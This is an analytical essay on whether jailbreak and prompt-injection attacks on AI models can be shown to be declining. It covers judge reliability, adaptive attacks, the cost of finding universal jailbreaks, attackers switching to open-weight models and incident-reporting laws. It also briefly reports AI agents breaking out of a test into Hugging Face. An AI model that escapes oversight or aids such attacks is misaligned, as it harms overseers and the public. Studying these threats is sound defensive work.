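*JailMeter* collected 330 replies to jailbreaks, excluding plain refusals, and labelled each by hand. Its published error rates imply that 73 of the replies (22%) were real successes. On the same replies, Chu and colleagues' judge would have given a success rate of about 92%, and another widely used judge, StrongREJECT, about 8%.

Chu and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 640 replies and found 95% agreement, while *JailMeter* puts the judge's accuracy at 29%. The results probably differ because *JailMeter* removed the refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge, applied its own definition of a complete answer, and ran the judge's instructions on GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4. Like an attack detector, a judge can score well on one collection and poorly on another.

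Upgrading the model behind a judge can be enough to make new results incomparable with old ones. *JailMeter* ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting judge missed every attack that had really succeeded. A laboratory can easily avoid this problem by saving every reply, so that it can judge the old and new ones again with the same judge, even after the model that wrote the old ones is no longer available.

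Filters create a similar problem. A hosted chatbot may screen prompts before they reach the model and check replies before they reach the user, while a researcher who downloads an open model usually tests it without either filter. When Chu and colleagues applied eight such defences together, the success rate of one popular human-written jailbreak fell from 57% to zero, and that of the method that held up best fell from 62% to 34%. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, too, some of the older attacks were blocked before they reached the model.

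If a company adds a filter between two reruns, its customers are better protected. But the model may be no safer, and another business that uses it without the filter gets no benefit. A rerun should therefore record which filters were active and, where possible, test the model with and without them.

Companies also withdraw old hosted models, so researchers cannot try new attacks on them. Researchers can keep open-weight models indefinitely. For hosted models, they could instead join two series of results through a model tested with both sets of attacks. Suppose success on the first set falls from 40% on model A to 20% on model B, and success on a newer set falls from 60% on model B to 45% on model C. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, an apparent decline of 62.5% from A to C. But if researchers chose the newer set because it worked on model B, each link adds its own selection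 effect, and the joined series could keep falling for years even if every model were equally safe.

All of this applies to the figures for resistance to prompt injection in system cards, the reports that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish with new models. A table comparing the old and new models on the same test is much more informative than two figures from separate cards, since the attacks, the judge or the filters may have changed between cards. The number of attempts also has to match. An injection that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a company could make the same model look very safe or very unsafe by changing how many attempts it allows.

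## Attackers who adapt or move to another target

Reruns use the same attacks each time, but real attackers notice when a method stops working. Their response determines whether a better defence reduces the number of attacks or only changes where and how people attack.

### Four responses to a stronger defence

When a provider blocks a popular jailbreak, the overall number of attacks falls only if some of the people who relied on it give up. They might instead refine the jailbreak (for example, by rewording the prompt until it gets through), switch to a different method, or take the same request to another company's model.

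| Response | In the provider's own data | In other providers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Attempts with the old method fall, and the rest stay level | No change |
| Refining the method | Many similar prompts come from the same accounts, and the success rate falls but may recover | No change |
| Switching method | Attempts with the old method fall, and attempts with another rise if the detector recognises it | No change |
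| Moving to another model | Attempts with the old method fall, and the rest stay level | Attempts rise, unless the attacker runs the new model privately |

A provider that sees only its own logs can't tell whether an attacker has given up or moved to another target. An attacker who switches to a method the detector misses also looks like one who gave up. ChatGPT refused to help one user with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user later came back with status reports. Without that return, the user would have looked like someone who gave up.

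### The argument from cost

The usual reason for expecting better safeguards to reduce attacks is economic:

- An attacker tries if the chance of success × the value of success is greater than the cost of trying. The cost includes time, fees and the risk of losing an account.
- Better safeguards lower the chance of success and raise the cost.
- Trying is therefore no longer worthwhile for some attackers, so attempts fall.

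The rule about when attackers try fits people who want money, such as scammers. It is a worse fit for people who jailbreak models out of curiosity or to impress others online, since a harder target may attract them more. Bounty hunters can earn more as safeguards improve, as when OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. A state agency may value success so highly that no realistic amount of effort or expense would stop it.

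Safeguards add work for whoever has to find a new jailbreak, but much less for people who copy one. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and 500 people use it, that averages less than a minute of searching per user.

Even if both premises hold, attempts may not fall, because the attackers who stay may try more often. Suppose 100 attackers each keep trying until they succeed once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, they need ten attempts each on average, or 1,000 in total. The provider then cuts the chance to 1%, and half of the attackers give up immediately. The other 50 now need an average of 100 attempts each, or 5,000 in total. The provider has halved the number of successes, but it now logs five times as many attempts. For attempts to fall, more than 90 of the 100 attackers would have to give up.

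Current models differ enough for this to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes test results for new models, including the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against the first model and 12 against the second. The real numbers are probably higher, because a model that refuses one attack is likely to refuse similar ones.

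### Published defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what attackers can achieve by refining their attacks. The researchers retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but had usually tested them with a fixed set of old attacks or with automated attacks designed for something else.

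Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the defended model's response to each input guides the choice of the next. They had several algorithms for this, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the approach that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the scoring system.

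Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences against prompt injection had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Competition participants also found 265 successful attacks against one and 178 against the other.

As in Takemoto's experiment with GPT-3.5, the success rate of old attacks was a poor guide to how well new ones would work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider the resources an attacker would need. They assumed that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether anyone could break it.

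They also argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if an attacker can beat it by running a cluster of processors for 24 hours. That standard is sensible for protecting something very valuable, but too strict for predicting how often people will attack, since someone who expects to make $200 from a scam won't rent a cluster for a day. The researchers also tested each defence alone, whereas large providers usually combine several.

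Adaptive attacks vary enormously in the resources they need. GCG, for example, sends a model about 256,000 queries to produce one short string of text. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that comparing attacks at a fixed number of queries ignores differences in computation per query, which can span orders of magnitude. They propose measuring the total computation an attack needs. This would work well for automated attacks, but not for jailbreaks that people invent by hand.

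### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

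This is a real improvement, but part of the difference arises because the experts broke the first system with a publicly known weakness. The 10 minutes therefore covers only finding and applying work that someone else had already done. For the second system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. Anyone who had that jailbreak before the company blocked it could probably have used it in minutes too.

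The effort required of attackers therefore depends on how long a jailbreak stays secret and how quickly the provider learns of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. If so, some jailbreaks probably remain usable longer than they would with better reporting.

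A comparison of two systems also can't represent the whole industry, and biology is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that December, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. An attacker could avoid much of the 40-fold increase by choosing a different company's model.

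Greater intelligence alone is unlikely to close these gaps. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI attributes the improvement mostly to the effort companies put into their defences.

Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because the experts change as well as the models. He says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If the team was more skilled when it tested the second system, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder that system would have been for the earlier team. But a new tool could cut the time from seven hours to one with no change in the model.

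The hours also measure how long it takes to make a model comply, but its answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. This matters less for AISI's universal jailbreaks than for many others, because AISI found that the information they extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model would give without safeguards. AISI found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers developed a universal cyber jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of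 pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

If the time required had risen another 40-fold, it would have been about 280 hours instead of six. The comparison is loose because cyberattacks and biology have different safeguards, but there is little sign that the earlier rate of improvement continued.

Automation could make expert hours a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models, had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attacks, with only one complete success. In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated method that also defeated them. Once a program can search for jailbreaks, the difficulty of finding a new one depends mainly on computing power and on how many queries the attacker can send before the provider closes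 the account.

### The price of a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has estimated the cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known techniques that people can combine into a jailbreak. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. In July 2026 they finished testing all 1,500 on four leading models, using 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

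Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so each was first tested on eight requests per domain. Only those that succeeded on at least half advanced to 24 new requests and then to the full 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random jailbreak found | Estimated cost of the first one, by domain |
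|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

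The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages, the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker usually needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who tries combinations one at a time, screens each with a few requests, tests the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first that works:

- expected cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

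FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), raises its cost estimate when the successful attack combinations are near-copies of each other, because a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break by chance than a model with ten separate weaknesses. The adjusted estimate, in the last column of the table, is a better guide to what an attacker would spend. The two measures can differ a lot. The announcement gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain, while the model of a careful attacker gives $206.

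The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The full report contradicts this, because neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the randomly generated jailbreaks worked in only one domain.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit on the average cost of finding a jailbreak; nobody actually found one for that amount. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work, at the 95% confidence level, so an attacker would need to try at least about 330 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the limit, though a lucky attacker could spend much less.

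The limit may be too high. It is $14,200 whether the attacker screens each combination with eight requests or tests every one on 103. By the published formula, screening should make the search about 13 times cheaper when almost nothing passes, which would put the limit nearer $1,100. The report doesn't explain why the figure hardly changes. A lower limit would leave the ranking of the four models the same but make the "hundredfold" gap between them much smaller.

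Timm and colleagues list several other limits. The cost is for an attacker who already has the toolkit. They checked whether answers were relevant and specific, but not whether they were correct. Their automated judges missed 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. Most importantly, they left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, the kind Nasr and colleagues used.

This omission probably explains why FAR.AI and AISI reached such different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in both generations within hours. However, OpenAI had fixed those specific attacks by the time FAR.AI tested the models. At an assumed $200 an hour, the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's limit. Hiring a skilled person may therefore be a much cheaper way to break the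 strongest models than a random search, but few people have that skill.

Neither hours nor dollars are a standard measure yet. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale for rating individual jailbreaks. The scale considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Ease of use matters a lot for predicting the number of attacks, because it determines how many people can copy a jailbreak once someone has found it.

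### When two of three models become too expensive

Suppose 300 attackers each value a successful jailbreak at $1,000, and 100 of them use each of models A, B and C. Finding a jailbreak costs $278 on each model, so attacking any of them is worthwhile. The companies behind A and B then improve their safeguards until a jailbreak costs $14,200, while C stays the same.

Nobody in this group will pay $14,200 for something worth $1,000, so attacks on A and B stop. The total number of attacks depends on what those 200 people do next.

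| Number of attackers | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| After, if everyone priced out moves to C | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| After, if half move and half give up | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| After, if everyone priced out gives up | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The companies behind A and B see exactly the same thing in all three outcomes, and could truthfully announce that they had eliminated this kind of attack. Only C's figures show how much of the decline is real. Dividing the rise on C by the fall on A and B gives the share of attacks displaced, which is 100%, 50% or zero. The net reduction is then

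- net reduction = fall on the defended models × (1 − share displaced)

If attackers compare only cost and value, they all move, because they can still get something worth $1,000 for $278. But if C is a weaker model, an attacker who expects only $200 from a success on it will give up, because the search costs more than that. Displacement therefore depends on how useful the poorly defended models are as well as how much they cost to break.

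The models that attackers can switch to are getting better at cyberattacks. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker who can't break the newest closed model can use an open-weight model that is only about half a year behind.

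Open-weight models are also very hard to defend. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and that the developer can't repair copies already in circulation. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, their use doesn't appear in any provider's logs. They may not need a jailbreak, because a model without refusals will answer harmful requests. If many attackers switched to these models, the number of jailbreaks could fall worldwide while just as many people used models to cause harm.

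### How many attackers move

FAR.AI argues in its announcement that an attacker who gets a refusal is "unlikely to give up and walk away" and will probably try other models. This is plausible, but the announcement doesn't support it with data on real attackers. Some of the groups that providers have investigated use several companies' models, so switching is clearly practical. No provider seems to have published a study that follows people after a refusal and counts how many try other models.

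Criminologists have studied the same question for decades for locks, street lighting and extra police patrols. They have often found that only part of the crime moves elsewhere, and that nearby places sometimes become safer too. Many offenders take opportunities that are close and familiar, and don't look for another target when one becomes harder.

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison to language models. Many other booters, the services that sell these attacks, were still open after the FBI's seizures in December 2018. If every customer had quickly moved to one of them, the total number of attacks would hardly have changed. Collier and colleagues estimated a 32% drop, which means that displacement was incomplete at first. The drop lasted only ten weeks, though, so a study would have found a large decline if it had stopped after a month but might have found none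 if it had begun after three.

Displacement may be faster for jailbreaks, because opening an account with another chatbot takes minutes and the attacker can paste in the same request. FAR.AI found that some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini, so some of an attacker's knowledge carries over. But people who try a jailbreak out of curiosity on the chatbot they already use have little reason to open a new account.

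If casual users give up and skilled attackers stay, attempts will fall by a much larger percentage than successes. Suppose casual users make 900 of every 1,000 attempts and succeed 1% of the time, while skilled attackers make the other 100 and succeed half the time. Casual users then succeed nine times and skilled attackers 50 times. If every casual user gives up and the skilled attackers carry on as before, attempts fall by 90% but successes fall by only 15%, from 59 to 50.

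## What evidence would establish a decline

Suppose a provider announces that a class of jailbreak is becoming less common. To establish this, it needs six premises:

1. It defined the class before collecting the data.
2. Attempts per unit of exposure fell.
3. Its detector caught the same share of attacks throughout.
4. New attacks did not become easier to make.
5. The attackers did not move to another model or method.
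6. Independent sources agree.

Each of the six premises is open to a serious objection. There are practical ways to check most of these objections, but no provider seems to have published evidence for all six premises.

### Objections and checks

If a provider decides in advance which class of attacks to count, the count will tend to fall even if attacks overall do not, because people keep inventing methods that don't fit the definition. Choosing the class afterwards is worse, because a provider that tracks 40 techniques and tests each for a change at the 5% level should expect about one to show a significant fall by chance, and could announce only that one. Publishing a dated definition before counting begins prevents this. The provider should also count attacks that have the same goal but use none of the listed techniques, since growth in that group would suggest that attackers had changed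 methods.

The attempt rate can also fall because harmless use has grown. Suppose a provider records 1,000 attempts in 5 million conversations, or 200 per million. A new customer's software then sends 5 million automated requests to sort invoices, and the rate drops to 100 per million, although the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. The provider can correct for this by calculating the rate separately for each product and averaging the results, weighted by the first year's mix of products.

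A provider can check whether detection has held steady by planting attacks in its own traffic. A team separate from the people who run the detector sends known jailbreaks from ordinary-looking accounts and records how many the detector flags. With about 200 planted attacks per period, the provider has an 80% chance of noticing a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Planting attacks takes far less work than labelling hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled conversations.

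Planted attacks test the detector only on tricks that the testers already know. Each batch should therefore include new attacks by outsiders who are trying to get past the detector, as well as a fixed set for comparison with earlier periods. The team also has to keep planted attacks out of the detector's training data, or the detector will learn to recognise those specific attacks. A random sample of traffic is still useful because a human reader may notice an attack unlike any in the planted set.

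Fewer attempts can mean that attacks have become easier. If attackers keep trying until one attempt works, a trick that doubles each attempt's chance of success halves the average number of attempts, while the number of successes stays the same. A provider can check for this by having testers regularly measure how much effort it takes to find a new jailbreak for both the current model and an older one. If both have become easier to break, the testers or their tools have probably improved, and real attackers may have improved too.

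Displacement is the hardest objection to answer. A provider can see that attackers have moved to a rival only if the rival counts the same class of attack over the same dates, so several companies would have to publish a joint count. Introducing a new safeguard in some countries a few months before others would also help, because the remaining countries would serve as a comparison, much as the US did for Britain's advertisements against booters. Neither check covers people who switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. Downloads of models with their refusals removed might give a rough idea of how many do, though many people who download one probably never attack anybody.

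Agreement between sources is stronger evidence of a decline when their errors are independent. Suppose three sources each have a 20% chance of showing a decline that didn't happen. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all three search for the same list of attack phrases, the chance could be close to 20%. Adding a source that can fail in a different way therefore strengthens the evidence more than adding another of the same kind.

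### What each explanation predicts

The table lists possible explanations for an apparent decline in jailbreaks at one provider and what we should see if each were true. "Fresh attacks" are ones that testers write against the current model. "Outside reports" include bounty submissions, published case studies and incident reports.

| Explanation | Flags per million conversations | Attacks in a random sample | Planted attacks caught | Success of fresh attacks | Attempts at other providers | Outside reports |
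|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real decline | Down | Down | Level | Level or down | Level | Down |
| Better defences, same attempts | Level | Level | Level | Down | Level | Down |
| Detector ageing | Down | Level | Down | Level | Level | Level |
| Displacement to another provider | Down | Down | Level | Level or down | Up | Down |
| Displacement to a privately run model | Down | Down | Level | Level or down | Level | Down |
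| Less reporting | Level | Level | Level | Level | Level | Down |

Flags and outside reports aren't enough to distinguish a real decline from either kind of displacement. Adding other providers' figures would show whether attackers had moved to a rival. But the rows for a real decline and for displacement to privately run models are the same in every column, so the two can't be told apart even with all six sources. A switch to a method that nobody recognises would also look like a real decline, because readers of the random sample would miss it too.

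Several explanations can also be true at once. If an ageing detector misses more attacks while attackers move over from a rival, the number of flags may stay level even though attacks are rising. Repeated scans would replace flags as the measure for hidden instructions in web pages, and decoy servers would replace them for access theft.

### How many months of data it takes

Attack counts vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs roughly this much data on each side of the change:

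- months = 7.85 × 2 × monthly variance / (fall in attacks per month)²

If a provider averages 100 attacks a month and each happens independently of the others, the variance of the monthly count is also 100 and the standard deviation is 10. A 20% fall is 20 attacks a month, so the analyst needs 7.85 × 200 / 400 ≈ 4 months of data before the fall and 4 months after it.

Attacks often come in campaigns, though. If the 100 attacks come from about ten campaigns of ten attacks each, and the number of campaigns varies from month to month with a variance of ten, the variance of the attack count is 10 × 10² = 1,000. Detecting the same 20% fall then takes about 39 months of data on each side, or six and a half years altogether. Counting campaigns instead of attacks doesn't help, because detecting a fall from ten campaigns to eight also takes 39 months on each side. Detecting a halving of attacks would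 take only about six months on each side.

Whether a larger provider could get an answer sooner depends on why attacks cluster. If campaigns are independent of each other, a provider with 10,000 attacks a month could detect a 20% fall with less than two weeks of data on each side. But if everyone responds to the same events, such as a new jailbreak spreading on social media, whole months will be busy or quiet. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that counts of hacking incidents fit a distribution of this kind:

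- variance = mean + mean² / θ

A smaller θ means more clustering. With θ at about 11, a mean of 100 attacks a month gives a variance of 1,000, as in the example above. At 10,000 attacks a month, the standard deviation is about 3,000, and detecting a 20% fall takes about 35 months on each side, only four months less than at 100 attacks a month. Several years of monthly counts from products of different sizes would show which pattern applies.

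### Estimating attacks that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many attacks are missing from both. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch has marks.

- estimated total = first list × second list / number on both lists

Suppose a provider's detector finds 60 attack campaigns in a year and outside researchers find 40, with 15 on both lists. The researchers found 15 of the detector's 60, or 25%. If they were equally likely to find the campaigns that the detector missed, their 40 are also 25% of the total, so the total is about 160. The two lists together contain 85 campaigns, so about 75 are on neither. Because the overlap is small, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 105 to 215.

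The estimate is too low when the lists share sources. If the researchers and the provider watched the same forum, the overlap might be 30 instead of 15, and the estimated total would be 80. So if two organisations began sharing information from one year to the next, their estimate could halve even if the number of campaigns stayed the same. Three lists make this easier to notice, because each pair gives its own estimate, and a pair whose estimate is much lower than the others probably shares sources.

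The estimate is also too low if the same attacks are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 crude attacks, each with an 80% chance of being on each list, and 100 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each list contains 90 attacks and 65 are on both, so the estimate is about 125 instead of 200. If half of the crude attackers switch to subtle methods, the estimate drops to about 90, even though there are still 200 attacks. Estimating crude and subtle attacks separately would solve this in principle, but in the first year only about one subtle attack would be on both lists, far too few for a useful estimate.

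### Were data breaches becoming more common?

Security researchers faced a similar question about data breaches in the United States, which company reports described as growing alarmingly. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested this in *Hype and heavy tails*, using a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. They included the 2,253 breaches between 2005 and September 2015 for which the list gave the number of exposed records, and separated malicious breaches, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops.

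For each group, they fitted models in which the average number of breaches per day stayed constant, followed a straight line, or followed a more complicated curve. The constant model had the best balance between fit and simplicity for both groups, and the same was true when they modelled the sizes of breaches. Breaches of at least 500,000 records showed no trend either.

The study also shows that comparing two years can be misleading. The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. The 2013 total included one breach first estimated at 200 million records and later revised to 3.1 million. That correction alone reduced the increase to 282%. When Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest simulated breaches with no underlying trend, an increase that large still occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons, because a few enormous breaches dominate the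 total.

Symantec had also reported 62% more breaches, and the researchers say that a rise of this size occurred in 14.0% of their simulated comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with their published model, whose parameters imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16, so a 62% jump should almost never happen by chance. The main result doesn't depend on the 14.0% figure. With a standard deviation of about 16, comparing the first five years with the last five would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 14% in annual breaches, so the study could have detected a moderate trend.

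The rate of breaches could have fallen even if the count stayed flat, because companies held more and more personal data over the period. The actual number of breaches could also have fallen, because the list contains only those that became public, and most states adopted disclosure laws during those years, which probably increased the share made public. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest suggest that defences and attacks may have improved at about the same pace. They also think the impact of breaches was probably growing, because criminals were finding it easier to make money from personal information.

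Other researchers, using different definitions, did find growth. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) focused on breaches of more than 50,000 records and found that the largest breaches made up a growing share of this group. They estimated that such a breach had about a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million records in 2015. The chance would have been about 4% in 2007 if the maximum possible size had been the same then.

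*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, with data up to September 2017, again found no trend in the overall number of breaches above 50,000 records. But the number of hacking breaches above 10,000 records grew by 8% a year, and the number above a million grew by 19%. Only 469 of the 2,253 breaches in the earlier study were hacking, so the total could easily show no trend even while hacking grew.

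The newest years in such data show too few breaches because many are reported late. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework* found only about 80% of the usual number in the last two years of its data. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) corrects for this with a method that insurers use for late claims. The method sorts past breaches by how long they took to be reported, and uses that pattern to predict how many recent ones have yet to be reported. For example, if 60% of breaches are usually reported within three months and the latest quarter has 60 reports so far, the estimated total is 100. If companies start reporting faster, the estimate will be too high.

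### What legally required reports will add

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. This could leave companies less free to choose which cases to publish, but the current laws cover few of the attacks that providers deal with every day.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

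- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

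An ordinary jailbreak, a hijacked email assistant or a stolen API key meets none of these definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said even this didn't meet the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that no such breakout has clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois will have similar laws, with essentially the same definition, from the start of 2027.

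California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year. No summary exists yet, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) points out that the summary won't reveal which models were involved, so readers won't be able to calculate a model's incident rate relative to its use.

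The yearly count could also change for administrative reasons. It covers incidents that the office has reviewed since its last summary, so a backlog would move some incidents into the next year's count. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional (the law uses "may" in Counsel Stack's text). The state can also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, which need not require any report to California. A White House task force is already designing a federal reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If California accepted that process as equivalent, the state's count could fall to zero even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

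Even a year with no incidents would be weak evidence of a decline, because it is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of up to three incidents a year. If incidents fell from four a year to two, detecting the change would take roughly 12 years of data from before the fall and another 12 from after it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta explain that the definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack, because it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The European Commission says in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches do count. OpenAI reported the attack anyway, and the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. A year-on-year rise in reports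 could just mean that more companies had adopted the Commission's broader reading.

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for these systems by 16 months, so the rules are unlikely to produce useful incident data about hidden instructions in résumés soon.

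Reporting rules may become broader. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that companies also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, though these are not yet law. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so a trend in them would take less time to detect. But most of the incidents behind these proposals involve models that misbehaved on their own, and the number of those could change independently of attacks by outsiders. A wider definition would also cause a jump in reports in its first year, so regulators would need to keep publishing the number of incidents that meet the old definition.

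### Is such a measurement possible, and is it necessary?

A sceptic could argue that none of this evidence can establish a decline, because the attacks that matter most go undetected. Any correction for undetected attacks relies on assumptions about them, and attackers have a strong incentive to make those assumptions false.

This is a good argument against estimating the total number of attacks worldwide, but a narrower claim can still be useful, and it doesn't require exact error rates. Suppose flags for one technique fell by 60% at a provider whose use was steady, after subtracting false alarms. If planted attacks show that sensitivity is still at least 80% of its earlier level, then attempts are at most 0.4 / 0.8 = 50% of what they were. A sceptic who thinks attempts haven't fallen at all would have to suppose that sensitivity to real attacks dropped by 60% while sensitivity to planted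 ones dropped by no more than 20%. That could happen, but new attacks written by outsiders would test it. The claim in the studies of booter takedowns was similarly limited. It concerned a market that also tried to stay hidden, and it held up well enough to be useful.

For a company choosing an email assistant, the number of attempted attacks matters little as long as harm is falling.

Harm is difficult to measure. To count a fraud, someone has to trace it back to a model, and the victim usually doesn't know that the scammer used one. A few large cases can also dominate the total, just as a few large data breaches can dominate the count of exposed records, so a fall from one year to the next may be due to chance.

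Falling harm is also a poor guide to whether a provider can relax its safeguards. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts a month used to produce 100 successes, and now there are only ten successes a month. A new filter may have cut the success rate from 10% to 1%, or attempts may have fallen to 100 a month. If the provider removes the filter because it annoys harmless users, monthly successes return to 100 in the first case but stay at ten in the second, because the filter didn't cause the drop.
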